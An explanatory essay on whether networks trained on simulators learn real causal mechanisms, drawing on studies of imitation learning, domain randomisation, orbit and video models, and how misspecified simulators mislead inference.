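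### Imitation can pick up a false cause

Robots can learn by imitating recorded demonstrations or by trial and error, often in a simulator. In imitation, a network learns to predict what an expert did in each situation, and it can predict well while relying on the wrong cause.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine, 2019) gives the well-known example of a network that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. The camera shows the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The driver brakes because of a pedestrian, but the network can predict braking more easily from the light.

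Suppose each stop lasts ten video frames and the light comes on one frame after the driver starts to brake. The rule "brake if the light is on" is then right in nine of the ten braking frames and misses only the first, in which the driver reacts to the pedestrian. When the network drives the car, the light is off at first, so the network doesn't brake and the light stays off. A network that couldn't see the dashboard would predict the recordings less easily but drive more safely.

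More recordings of the same kind wouldn't correct the mistake. De Haan and colleagues trained a network that could act on different sets of possible causes, then found the right set by letting the network drive or by asking an expert. Both methods add information that the recordings lack.

Trial and error provides this information automatically. A simulated car that waits for the light will hit the pedestrian, and the training algorithm will make that behaviour less likely. The data are interventional because the network chooses its own actions, partly at random, instead of learning from the recorded choices of a driver who had reasons for them. Simulation makes this practical because the car can have thousands of collisions without injuring anyone.

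The benefit comes from acting, not from the simulator, so a network that only imitates demonstrations recorded in a simulator can make the same mistake about the brake light.

### Domain randomisation

A policy, the network that chooses a robot's actions, can learn to exploit details of one simulator that don't match the real robot. Domain randomisation makes this harder by changing the simulator throughout training:

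1. The program draws a random setting, such as the weight of an object, the friction of the floor, the strength of the motors, the delay in the sensors and the position of the camera.
2. The policy attempts the task in that simulated world.
3. The program scores the attempt, for example by how close the object ends up to its target.
4. The training algorithm makes actions that led to high scores more likely.
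5. The program repeats this with new settings, often millions of times, before developers put the policy on the real robot.

The real robot's setting is unknown, but the policy can infer it from its own recent motion. Suppose a robot pushes a box across a floor with force F. The box accelerates at

a = F/m − μg

where m is its mass, μ is the friction coefficient and g is about 10 metres per second squared. If a push of 10 newtons gives an acceleration of 3, the box might weigh 2 kilograms with a μ of 0.2, or 1 kilogram with a μ of 0.7. A second push, of 20 newtons, would give 8 in the first case and 13 in the second. After two different pushes, the robot has enough information to tell the boxes apart.

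Nobody has to program this calculation. If the policy receives its last few commands and the motions that followed, it can learn to push heavy boxes differently from slippery ones, because doing so earns higher scores. This is again amortised inference, but here the robot chooses its own experiments. A policy without this recent history has to use the same push for both boxes.

Some developers first train the policy with the simulator's true settings as input, then train a separate network to estimate those settings from recent motion. The real robot uses the estimates because the true values aren't available.

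The method depends on the range of simulated settings. If the real floor is more slippery than any simulated one, the policy may fail. A very wide range can make the policy too cautious, since it has to prepare for conditions that never occur. The form of the equations matters too. No choice of m and μ makes a rigid box behave like a bag of rice, which changes shape when the robot touches it.

Developers who sell simulation acknowledge this difficulty. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a system that reconstructs a real task as a simulation and then varies its appearance, clutter, physics and camera angles. The company claims policies trained entirely in these simulations work directly on several kinds of real robot and run reliably for hours. But it also says simple models can't fully capture how cables, packaging and tools deform, so it uses different modelling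 techniques for different tasks.

The system builds each simulation from recordings of the real robot, its surroundings and demonstrations of the task. World Labs describes the policy as learning with "zero real-world training data". This is true in that the policy does not train directly on the recordings, but part of what it learns still comes from them through the simulator.

### Training a robot model without robots

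A simulator may not need to contain a robot at all. Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robot Behavior Priors from Non-Robotic Synthetic Data*, trained a PFN on three kinds of abstract decision problem:

- random worlds in which each action leads to a new state and a policy plans several steps ahead;
- single choices in which the best action depends on the current state;
- systems that change smoothly over time, with each action giving them a fixed push.

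None of these has joints, sensors or a physical task. The network receives up to 1,000 examples of states and actions from a new system and predicts the actions in other states.

The researchers tested the network on recordings from a car, a robot arm, a four-legged robot and a pair of drones. They sorted each robot's actions into 64 groups, so random guessing would be right 1.6% of the time. The network was right 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.9% for the same architecture trained on TabPFN's random causal systems.

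Most of this success seems to come from a simple regularity: real robots move smoothly, and their actions tend to be similar from one moment to the next. A network trained only on the smoothly changing systems did about as well on the real robots as one trained on all three kinds of problem, so the network may have learned little about planning or cause and effect.

To compare with real training data, the researchers trained the same architecture on three simulated robot-arm tasks and two of the real datasets, the car and the arm. This network did far better than the abstract network on the datasets it had trained on, but no better than chance on the others. A separate comparison on simulated groups of robots showed a similar pattern.

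| Training data | Accuracy on the three tasks used to train the robot-data network | Accuracy on the three other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot groups | 83% | 27% |
| Abstract decision problems | 55% | 61% |

The variety of the training data probably explains part of the difference. The abstract network trained on millions of different systems, while the networks trained on robot data had only three or five datasets. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues caution that their networks are small and that larger models trained on many robots have generalised much better.

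Combining the two kinds of data worked less well than the researchers expected. They continued training the abstract network on recordings from one robot. With few recordings, it beat a network trained from scratch on the same data, but on some datasets the network trained from scratch overtook it after only 1,000 to 5,000 examples. The researchers suspect that the two stages of training conflict, because the first rewards adapting to new systems and the second rewards fitting one system closely.

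All of these scores measure how well a network predicts recorded actions, and the brake-light network would also do well at that. In a further small test, the researchers used predicted drone commands to calculate where a drone would be after about 15 seconds, and the average error was under half a metre. The network didn't fly a drone, so the results don't show whether it would choose good actions when those actions determined what happened next.

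## How can one tell whether a model has learned the mechanism?

A network can predict recorded behaviour from a shortcut, as the driving network did with the brake light. Accurate prediction therefore can't show whether a model has learned the mechanism, and planetary motion is another example. In the 17th century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, so anyone who fits an ellipse to a planet's past positions can predict where it will go. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance. For an undisturbed planet, fitting an ellipse and calculating the effect of Newton's force give the same forecast.

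Suppose the sun suddenly lost half its mass. A planet on a circular orbit moves at a speed v with

v² = GM/r

where M is the sun's original mass, r the distance between them and G a constant. To escape from a sun of mass M/2, the planet needs v² = 2G(M/2)/r, which is also GM/r. Newton's law therefore predicts that the planet will leave for good, while someone who extends the old curve will predict that it keeps circling. A test on undisturbed orbits can't show which method a model uses.

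### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict the planets' next positions from their earlier positions at regular intervals. Its predictions on new systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. Its squared error when predicting one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a forecast that repeats the last position.

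The researchers then tested how the network extrapolates from a little new information. A physicist who saw a few forces would use Newton's law to fill in the rest. Their test, called an inductive bias probe, has three steps:

1. They create 100 small datasets in which each label is a simple function of the planet's true state, such as its relative position and velocity.
2. They fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each dataset.
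3. They compare the copies' predictions for pairs of new inputs. If the network relies on the true state, two orbits in nearly the same state should get nearly the same predictions.

The network failed this test. It often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the network to predict the force itself, which Newton's law gives as

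F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses. They applied symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to the network's predictions for five samples of solar systems. The search returned five different formulas, all wrong. Three of them left out distance altogether, including cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). When the researchers gave a simple nearest-neighbour model the true state, the same search recovered Newton's law from its predictions every time.

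That model had an advantage over the transformer, which was given only positions, because a light planet's mass hardly affects its orbit. The researchers allowed for this by including two true forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data, so that only the distance changed within a system. The transformer still failed, as did another trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses.

However, little in the training data required the network to learn about forces. Vafa and colleagues left out the pull between planets and calculated each path from Kepler's equation, so every orbit was an ellipse. The simulations also didn't include suns losing mass or passing stars disturbing planets. A network that had learned only about ellipses could predict all of this data.

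Experiments with the board game Othello gave a similar result. Networks trained on lists of moves almost always chose legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board, it often got the pieces wrong but produced a board with exactly the right set of legal moves. It had apparently kept only what it needed for its original task. Networks that did better on the probe also tended to do better when they learned new tasks about the board.

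### A network that sees only two positions

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) got a transformer to represent forces by changing its training in three ways. Vafa's group had turned each coordinate into one of 7,000 separate symbols, so their network had to learn which symbols stood for neighbouring places. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead. They also added noise to the past positions, which taught the network to recover from its own small errors. Finally, they gave it only the last two positions.

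Two positions are enough because over a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give approximately

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + a(Δt)²

where a is the acceleration due to gravity. A network that sees 100 positions can fit an ellipse instead. To find out what each network had learned, the researchers tried to read several quantities from its internal activity with a linear formula. A score of 1 means a perfect reading.

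| Quantity | Network that sees 2 positions | Network that sees 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| Shape of the ellipse | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network given 100 positions made better forecasts, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. A developer who chose between the two networks by accuracy would therefore have rejected the one that represented the force.

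The result for two positions is less surprising than it looks, because rearranging the equation above gives the acceleration from the previous, current and next positions. A network that predicts the next position accurately therefore already has nearly everything needed to compute the force. Every simulated sun also had the same mass, so training couldn't have taught the network the effect of a heavier one. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that has learned forces would perform better in unfamiliar situations.

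Reading a quantity from a network also doesn't prove that the network uses it. Butkus and Kriegeskorte had stronger evidence, because when they altered the coefficient stored in their transformer's activity, its answers changed to match. Even with such evidence, interpreting a model is different from interpreting the world, as Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) argue in *From Observation to Insight*. They report that researchers have found features inside protein models that match known binding sites, but that the internal patterns in models of single cells reflected which genes are active together, not which genes control others.

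### Videos of simulated motion

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested an even simpler law, that a ball keeps moving at the same speed if nothing acts on it. They trained video networks from scratch on simulated clips, then showed them three frames and had them generate the rest. For speeds and sizes within the training range, the largest network had an average speed error of 0.012. The method for measuring speed had an error of 0.010, so the network's predictions were almost perfect. Outside the training range, the error was 0.427.

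More data didn't solve the problem. A medium-sized network's error outside the range was 0.433 after training on 30,000 videos, 0.328 after 300,000 and 0.358 after 3 million.

Further tests suggested that the networks were imitating the most similar training videos:

- After training on only very slow and very fast balls, a network made medium-speed balls speed up or slow down towards one of the familiar speeds.
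- After training on fast balls moving in both directions, a network sometimes made a slow ball turn round.
- After training on red balls and blue squares, a network turned blue balls into squares and red squares into balls, without exception in 1,400 tests.

The networks were better at combining familiar objects. Kang and colleagues simulated scenes with a red ball and four other objects, chosen from eight types. When a network was trained on six of the 70 possible combinations, human judges found its videos physically implausible for 67% of new scenes. Training on 60 combinations reduced this to 10%.

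Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, report much better results with a swinging lamp. They fine-tuned each of six existing video models on 5,206 simulated videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. The models received the movement of the ceiling and learned to generate the movement of the lamp. The training objective had no physics term.

One of their tests concerns a small effect that a model could easily miss. A pendulum takes slightly longer to complete a wide swing than a narrow one. Its period is roughly

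T = T₀(1 + θ²/16)

where T₀ is the period of a very small swing and θ is the largest angle, in radians. The exact formula gives a period 7.1% longer at 60 degrees than at 10. Most swings in the training videos were small, so this effect and related ones accounted for only 0.74% of the lamp's squared movement. Five of the six models still reproduced it after seeing two seconds of motion. They weren't just copying the period they had seen, because most of the effect remained when the researchers replaced those two seconds with a false swing whose period ignored the angle.

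The researchers also halved, replaced or stopped the shaking halfway through the earthquake, which never happened in the training videos. The best model, Wan, followed 60 of 63 of these changes accurately. It also handled lamps longer and shorter than any in training. The nearest training lengths differed from the true ones by 14–17%, but the length implied by the motion Wan generated was typically within about 6%. This is evidence that Wan wasn't simply imitating the nearest example. When the researchers gave Wan a photograph of a real lamp, the timing of the generated swing matched the equation of motion, but they didn't compare it with a film of that lamp in a real earthquake.

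This ability didn't come from the simulated videos alone. The researchers trained two smaller networks on the same videos without starting from an existing video model. Their errors on ordinary test cases were about half as large as Wan's, and both reproduced the longer period of wide swings. But when a picture contained three lamps, both networks merged the lamps into one, while all six larger models kept them separate and at least three gave each lamp its own period.

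A model can also fail a test for reasons other than not having learned the law. When the researchers showed a model called Hunyuan a single picture of a lamp held at 60 degrees, the lamp stayed frozen in the air. When they showed it two seconds of motion ending in the same position, the lamp swung correctly. Hunyuan had learned how the lamp moves but couldn't work out the starting conditions from one picture. In a separate experiment with a block rocking on the floor, another model, Wan, did miss part of the physics. The block lost only 31% as much speed as it should have when it hit the floor.

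Li and colleagues used pretrained models and tested them only slightly beyond the training range, whereas Kang's group trained models from scratch and tested a different kind of motion. The two studies don't show which difference matters most. The survey *World Models* (2026) leaves open whether a model can learn the mechanism from video alone or must also intervene.

### When good performance requires a causal model

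Good performance guarantees causal knowledge in some circumstances. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes a decision and receives a score. Someone intervenes on the environment and tells the agent what has changed. The agent's regret is the gap between its average score and the best possible average. If its regret is zero under every such change, its decisions are enough to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities for all the variables that influence the score.

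The frozen pipes show how this works. Suppose an agent scores a point for correctly guessing whether the pipes will freeze, without seeing the weather. We tell it that the heating will be off, and that with probability p someone will freeze the pipes deliberately. The chance of frozen pipes is then

p + (1 − p)q

where q is the risk without heating. The best guess changes from "not frozen" to "frozen" when this chance passes 50%. If the agent switches at p = 1/6, q must be 40%. If it switches at p = 4/9 when the heating is on, the risk with heating must be 10%. We can therefore learn from the guesses alone that heating lowers the risk by 30 percentage points. The proof uses switching points like these to reconstruct the rest of the system, including variables that the agent never sees.

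A second theorem covers nearly optimal agents. When their regret is small, the errors in the reconstructed probabilities grow in proportion to it, and weak causal links may be lost. A third theorem shows the converse, that an agent with an accurate causal model can find good decisions after any of these changes.

The theorems have demanding conditions. The agent must do well under interventions on every relevant variable, including hidden ones, and under random mixtures of those interventions. The best decision must depend on the state of the environment. The decision must not affect the variables that determine the score, which rules out tasks such as driving a car. Richens and Everitt expect to be able to remove this last restriction. The theorems also have rare exceptions, in which the probabilities happen to hide a causal link.

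No developer can test a model on every possible intervention, and passing a hundred such tests doesn't satisfy the theorems' conditions. The theorems also don't specify how a network stores its knowledge, so a huge table listing the best decision for every intervention would meet the conditions even though it contained no equations. The theorems don't show that training will produce an agent that meets the conditions, either. As Richens and Everitt point out, an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data don't identify. If all the tests take place in a simulator, an agent needs to learn only the simulator's causal model.

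Vafa's orbit network did well only on undisturbed orbits, which is consistent with the theorems. A follow-up, *General agents contain world models* (2025), adds that even an optimal agent need not learn how its actions change the world if its objective depends only on immediate results.

### Language models taught by simulators

Sim2Reason, a Carnegie Mellon University project described in *CMU Researchers Train AI To Learn From Simulations* (Lindahl, 2026), uses simulations to teach language models to reason about causes. Its program builds scenes with pulleys, colliding objects or blocks on slopes, simulates them and records quantities such as force and momentum. It then generates questions about the scenes, such as when an object will hit the ground or what mass would produce a given path. The simulator supplies the correct answers, and language models train on progressively harder questions.

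According to Lindahl, the trained models could solve some problems from the International Physics Olympiad, a competition for secondary school students. This suggests that training on simulated scenes can help with problems written by people. But language models have usually been trained on a lot of physics text before this, so they may have become better at using equations they had already learned. The university's account gives no scores to show how much the simulations added.

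In *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training* (2024), Aniket Vashishtha and colleagues trained a small transformer from scratch on generated examples of general causal rules, such as "if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C". After training mainly on simple chains, it could apply the rules to longer chains and to graphs with branches. Such a model can work out what follows from a causal graph, but someone still has to tell it whether A causes B.

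### Tests that can expose a shortcut

Developers can make shortcuts easier to detect by leaving whole interventions out of the training data. Suppose an epidemic simulator includes school closures, which cut transmission by 30%, and masks, which cut it by 20%. The model is trained on each measure alone and tested on both together. If the simulator multiplies the two effects, transmission falls to 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of its original level, a cut of 44%. A model that had learned to add the effects would predict a cut of 50%.

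A network cannot infer the size of a school closure's effect in this simulator if it was neither trained on school closures nor given information about their effect. A fair test therefore uses familiar interventions in combinations, strengths or timings that were held out of training, or describes a new intervention in terms that the model learned during training.

Developers can test a network on a second simulator, preferably written by another team, to check whether the network relies on accidental features of the first. The second simulator should represent the same mechanism but differ in details such as the time step and the type of noise. Developers can also change one component of a simulator at a time. If they change only how many cases the simulated agency reports, a good estimate of R₀ should stay about the same. If they make people infectious for longer, the estimate should rise,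 provided the reported cases contain enough information to show the difference.

Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Causal Machine Learning Requires Rigorous Synthetic Experiments for Broader Adoption* that simulated tests are essential for finding out what a causal machine learning method can do. They are responding to critics who say the field relies too heavily on such tests. They agree that current evaluations don't show whether methods are reliable, and propose principles for designing better ones.

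Comparing predictions with real experiments also tests whether the simulator's mechanism is right. For the hospital, the model would be given the historical records, but not the results of a randomised trial, and would predict the effect of treatment. If the trial had 500 patients in each group and found recovery rates of 70% with treatment and 50% without, it would estimate the effect at 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6. This would rule out a prediction of −4 points but not one of +15. A model could get one average right by luck, so a convincing test would need several trials or separate predictions for different kinds of patient.

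Posner and colleagues cite a study in which large models of single cells predicted the effects of altering a cell's genes no better than simpler methods did. Those models had learned from measurements of real cells, but a simulator-trained model would need to pass the same kind of test. The Causal Chambers allow similar tests on physical devices.

### Tracing a prediction back to simulations

Dudley and Eisenberg propose a way to explain a prediction by finding the simulations that the network treats as most similar to the real case. They call it back-to-simulation attribution:

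1. They build a library of simulated runs and keep the settings that produced each one.
2. They pass the real data and every run through the network and record its internal representation of each.
3. They give each run a weight, which is larger the closer its representation is to that of the real data. They scale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. They report the settings of the runs with their weights, as a distribution over possible mechanisms.

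For example, suppose a library contains three outbreaks with R₀ values of 2, 3 and 5, and the network gives them weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The weighted average is 2.6, and the largest weight shows that the network treats the real outbreak as most like the one with an R₀ of 2.

An ordinary network may measure similarity by features that help it forecast but reveal little about the mechanism. Dudley and Eisenberg therefore add a second training objective, which rewards weights that match the probabilities Bayes' rule would give to the settings. They prove that if training succeeds and the library covers the possible settings densely enough, the weighted averages converge on the correct Bayesian ones. They tested the method on simulated epidemics with two unknown rates, using a library of 2,000 runs, and report that it accurately recovered the average and spread of the plausible values.

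These probabilities are correct only for the simulated world. Every candidate explanation comes from the library and the weights always add up to 1, so the method assigns all the probability to simulated mechanisms even if all of them are wrong. For example, the network that forecast dengue was trained only on diseases that pass directly between people. If this method's library contained only the same kinds of outbreak, it would attribute dengue to direct transmission, because no run would include a mosquito.

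A user could check the distances before scaling to see whether any simulation resembles the real data. A large distance would be a useful warning, but a small one wouldn't confirm the mechanism. Mosquito-borne and directly transmitted outbreaks can produce similar curves, so finding out how dengue spreads would require intervening on the mosquitoes.

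## What happens when the simulator is wrong?

The main objection to learning causes from a simulator is that the network learns the theory of causes held by the simulator's programmers instead of discovering the causes itself. If they left mosquitoes out of a dengue simulator, more training on its data won't teach the network that mosquitoes spread the disease.

The best reply is that developers don't have to commit to one theory. Dudley and Eisenberg point out that adding mechanisms to a traditional model can make its parameters impossible to estimate, so modellers usually remove as many as they can. A network can instead train on a broad family of simulators and learn which mechanisms matter in each case. People then supply the candidate explanations, and the network uses real data to select among them. In a test on simulated data, their network identified which epidemics had a latent stage.

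This reply fails if two candidates produce the same data, as the two rival hospital models do. It also fails if the true mechanism isn't among the candidates. Dudley and Eisenberg accept this, writing that simulation-based learning "cannot compensate for a fundamentally misspecified scientific model". Adding candidates helps only if someone thinks of the right one. If the simulator includes many irrelevant mechanisms, the network may also need more capacity and more examples than the developers can provide.

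### A bound on the damage

Dudley and Eisenberg use a standard result to bound how much harm a wrong simulator can do. Let R_real(f) be the average loss of a predictor f on real cases, R_sim(f) its average loss on simulated cases, and L the largest possible loss. The total variation distance, Δ, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the simulator and reality give to any event. If Δ is 0.05, the two probabilities differ by at most 5 percentage points for every event.

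For any predictor, the two average losses differ by at most LΔ, because at most a share Δ of the probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, and moving it changes the loss by at most L. Let g be the trained network, h the best possible predictor for real cases and s the best for simulated ones. Then

1. R_real(g) ≤ R_sim(g) + LΔ
2. R_real(h) ≥ R_sim(h) − LΔ
3. R_sim(h) ≥ R_sim(s), since nothing beats s on simulated data.

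Combining these gives

R_real(g) − R_real(h) ≤ [R_sim(g) − R_sim(s)] + 2LΔ

Suppose the loss runs from 0 to 1, the network's excess loss on simulated data is 0.02, and Δ is 0.05. Its excess loss on real data is then at most 0.02 + 2 × 1 × 0.05 = 0.12. More simulated data can shrink only the 0.02, so even a perfectly trained network would have a bound of 0.10.

Dudley and Eisenberg tested the bound on a small simulated system by gradually changing its equations after training. The network's error rose smoothly and stayed well below the bound. The bound can easily become useless for long records. Suppose a simulator's daily figures have normally distributed noise and are too high by a fifth of a standard deviation. Δ is then about 0.08 for one day and about 0.68 for 100 independent days, and at 100 days the bound exceeds the largest possible loss.

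Nobody knows Δ for a real system. Dudley and Eisenberg suggest that experts estimate an upper limit from data and scientific knowledge, then use it as a safety margin. But comparing real and simulated reporting delays, for example, gives only a lower limit, because the distributions may also differ in ways nobody measured. The upper limit depends on the experts' confidence that they haven't left anything out, and whether they have is the point in dispute.

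### Why matching the records isn't enough

Suppose treatment adds 20 points to the recovery rate in the real hospital, but the programmer wrote the rival model, in which treatment subtracts 4. The two models agree on every recorded quantity, so Δ is exactly zero for the records, but it is 0.12 for patients treated at random. The simulator therefore passes every check against historical data even though its treatment effect is wrong by 24 points.

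A network trained on randomised runs of this simulator would be off by 12 percentage points on the recovery rates both with and without treatment. Its excess squared error would be only 0.12², or 0.0144, but a hospital that used its estimates to choose treatments would treat nobody, and 50% of its patients would recover instead of 70%.

*Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq et al., 2023) applies this reasoning to digital twins, which are simulators meant to predict how a real process will respond to interventions. Without further assumptions, such as no hidden confounding, even unlimited records can't show that a twin's predictions are correct, but they can show that some are wrong. In the hospital example, the recovery rate if everyone were treated must lie between 29% and 79%. This would refute a simulator that predicted 85%, but not one that predicted 58% or 70%.

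The researchers tested the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body, against records of 11,677 intensive-care patients with sepsis. They looked at the first four hours of care, in which doctors chose doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. For each sequence of doses, they calculated the range of average results consistent with the records, then checked whether Pulse's average fell outside it. After correcting for testing 1,442 hypotheses, they found errors in Pulse's results for 10 physiological quantities. Pulse consistently underestimated skin temperature and blood chloride, and overestimated sodium and glucose.

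Comparing Pulse's predictions directly with the records would have been misleading. In one case, Pulse's average bicarbonate level was close to the recorded average, but the test refuted the prediction. In another, the two averages were further apart, but the test found no error. The recorded average covers only patients whose doctors chose those doses, and these patients may differ from the ones for whom Pulse makes its prediction. A prediction that the test does not refute may still be wrong. Cornish and colleagues also assume that the process stays the same after testing.

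Fitting a simulator to data can hide a fault even without confounding. *When Noise Estimation Hides Basis Misspecification in Repeated Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2026) examines models that estimate both a hidden quantity and the measurement noise from indirect measurements. As the researchers made the model less suitable, the share of its intervals that contained the hidden quantity fell from 85% to 33%. Its intervals for the measurements still contained about the right share of them, because the noise estimate included the model's errors. Fixing the noise at its true level exposed the problem but didn't improve the estimates of the hidden quantity.

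### Wrong parameters, missing mechanisms and wrong reporting

How a fault shows itself depends on which part of the simulator is wrong.

A simulator can have the right mechanism but too narrow a range of parameters. If every simulated outbreak has an R₀ between 1 and 4, the ideal network under squared error can't return more than 4, because it averages labels that never exceed 4. For a disease with an R₀ of 6, its estimates will tend to collect near the top of the range. Developers can check for this pattern and retrain with different ranges to see how much the answers change. *Effortless, Simulation-Efficient Bayesian Inference using Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) found in a simple test that a wrong parameter distribution did more damage than a wrong rule for generating data from the parameters.

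If a simulator omits a mechanism, some of its answers may be wrong while others remain accurate. *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025) gives the example of a pendulum simulator without damping, the gradual loss of motion to friction. When applied to a damped pendulum, the simulator gave the wrong amplitude but an accurate frequency, so checking only the frequency would not have revealed the error.

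Dudley and Eisenberg consider a missing mechanism the hardest fault to diagnose. Removing a mechanism from the simulator and retraining can show whether it matters, as with the SEIR-only training set for epidemic forecasts, but this test doesn't work for a mechanism the simulator never included. The available signs are errors that are consistently in the same direction, failures confined to certain conditions, and expert knowledge of a process that the simulator lacks.

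The observation model is easier to check because developers can often measure reporting directly, for instance by comparing when tests were taken with when their results were published. *Robust Neural Posterior Estimation and Statistical Model Criticism* (2022) altered simulated epidemic data to imitate weekend reporting delays, which the simulator didn't include. The paper's method identified the affected statistic, the similarity between one day's figures and the next, while most other summaries of the epidemic still looked normal.

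### Confidently wrong answers

When the simulator is wrong, even the correct Bayesian calculation for it may give a misleading answer, and the network may also fail to reproduce that calculation. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (2024) compared a network with a standard sampling method. The two methods gave almost identical results when the simulator was right, but their results differed considerably when it was wrong. Real data then lie outside the network's training range, so the network has to extrapolate. According to *BayesFlow 2* (2026), which describes a software package for training such networks, the output may then reflect the training distribution and the network's design.

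The network doesn't necessarily become less certain when the simulator is wrong. In a simple example where the 2022 study could calculate the right answer, the standard network gave a narrow range of plausible values far from that answer.

Kelly, Warne and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, show how hard such failures are to predict. Their simulator generates a series by the rule

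yₜ = wₜ + θwₜ₋₁

where each w is random noise with a variance of 1 and θ is between −1 and 1. The variance of y is 1 + θ², so it is never below 1. The "real" series came from a different process, with an expected variance of about 0.0007 and no correlation between successive values. No θ can reproduce that variance, but zero is the sensible choice because it at least gives the right correlation.

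Two networks given the same simulator and data produced different estimates of θ. With a network trained to estimate θ directly, the estimate settled near zero. With one trained to estimate how probable the data are for each θ, it settled at the edge of the allowed range. A user who saw a low error on held-out simulations would have had no warning about either network. As Kelly and colleagues note, that low error confirms only that a network works on data from the assumed simulator.

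The problem also arises between simulators built by experts. *Mitigating Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference for Galaxy Clustering* (2025) reports that a system trained on one set of simulated universes gave biased estimates of how clumpy matter is in universes from other simulators. On real observations, networks with similar validation scores gave very different estimates.

### How well do warning tests work?

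Disagreement like this can be a sign that the simulator is wrong. *Simulation-based inference with deep ensembles* (2025) trains several networks and checks whether their answers diverge. In the paper's example, an ordinary chi-squared test of the fit to the data would have detected the fault about as well, and neither signal was strong. The BayesFlow software checks whether the network's internal summary of the real data is typical of its summaries of simulated data.

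In *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation*, Chatha, Bu and Zelner (2026) measured how often such a test rejects wrong epidemic models. They trained a network to estimate how probable any dataset is under a given simulator. The test rejects the simulator if the real data are less probable than nearly all the datasets the simulator generates. They generated 1,000 outbreaks from an SIR model, each with 100 people and ten time steps, and tested five simulators on them. The table gives each simulator's rejection rate at the 5% level and its average squared prediction error after fitting.

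| Simulator | Difference from the true model | Rejected | Error after fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIR | None | 4% | 0.163 |
| Constant risk | Infection doesn't depend on how many people are infectious | 42% | 0.085 |
| SI | People stay infectious forever | 42% | 0.128 |
| SIRS | Immunity can wear off | 4% | 0.120 |
| SEIR | Has a latent stage | 35% | 0.912 |

Each wrong model was rejected in fewer than half of the trials. Some missed rejections are unavoidable, because SIRS behaves like SIR if immunity lasts long enough, and an outbreak that dies out immediately provides little evidence about any mechanism.

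The constant-risk model is the most worrying because it contains no contagion, yet someone who chose the model with the lowest error would have picked it in 90% of trials. Its infection risk is the same however many people are infectious, so it would predict that isolating patients has no effect.

The researchers then studied a real influenza epidemic on the island of Tristan da Cunha in 1971. It infected 273 of 284 islanders, about a third of them twice, in two waves within 59 days. The researchers compared six explanations for the reinfections, including a mutation of the virus and a delay before people became immune, and added a baseline model in which nobody could be infected twice. After correcting for multiple tests, they could not reject any of the seven at the 5% level. They were surprised that this included the baseline, and suggest that the test lacked power on these data, perhaps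 because the case counts were noisy or because each outbreak consisted of many values.

Comparing the models with one another was more informative, giving strong evidence against the baseline and favouring the mutation and delayed-immunity models. An earlier analysis of the same epidemic had also favoured delayed immunity, along with a model in which some people never became immune. The two analyses therefore differ on whether a change in the virus is a leading explanation.

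These results also weaken the case for very broad simulators. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) found that its test for misspecification became more powerful with more data but less powerful when the model had many parameters to estimate. A broader simulator is more likely to include the true process, but if it doesn't, it can more easily fit the data anyway, which makes the error harder to detect.

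Some methods try to make the network robust instead of only warning the user. *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* (Kelly and Frazier, 2026) concentrates training on simulations close to the real data and lets the network allow for a mismatch. This improved accuracy in two synthetic examples and one real one. *Does Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Improve the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference?* (Elsemüller, Pratz and colleagues, 2025) tests methods that train a network to summarise real and simulated data in the same way. These methods helped with noise that the simulator left out, but could fail when the parameter distribution was wrong, because the network learned to ignore the differences that would have corrected it. A user therefore has to know what kind of fault the simulator has before choosing a method.

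None of these tests would distinguish between the rival hospital models. They detect real data that are unusual for the simulator, and the hospital's records are typical of both models.

### When nobody agrees on the mechanism

Epidemiologists at least agree that infectious people infect others, but Jay Forrester, an electrical engineer who turned to social science, simulated systems whose basic mechanisms were in dispute. *Limits to Simulated Growth* (Recht, 2026) retells the history of Forrester's work as a warning.

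In 1971 Forrester argued that four well-meant policies were making American inner cities worse: job programmes, training for the poorest, federal subsidies and low-cost housing. In his simulation, cheap housing attracted more people than the job market could support, which led to overcrowding and kept wealthier residents away. Forrester then simulated the whole world and predicted collapse by 2071 unless governments curbed population growth and resource use. A team led by Dennis Meadows used this approach in *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which sold 12 million copies.

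Recht remarks that a dispassionate observer might say Forrester's "simulation matched his politics". A made-up example shows how easily that can happen. Suppose a city builds 1,000 cheap homes, which also creates 600 jobs. Unemployment rises by 400 if the homes attract 1,000 job-seekers from elsewhere, but falls by 300 if they attract only 300 because most of the homes go to people already living in the city. The programmer's rule for how many people move therefore determines whether the policy works in the simulation. Past records may not show which rule is right, since cities may build cheap housing where unemployment is already high.

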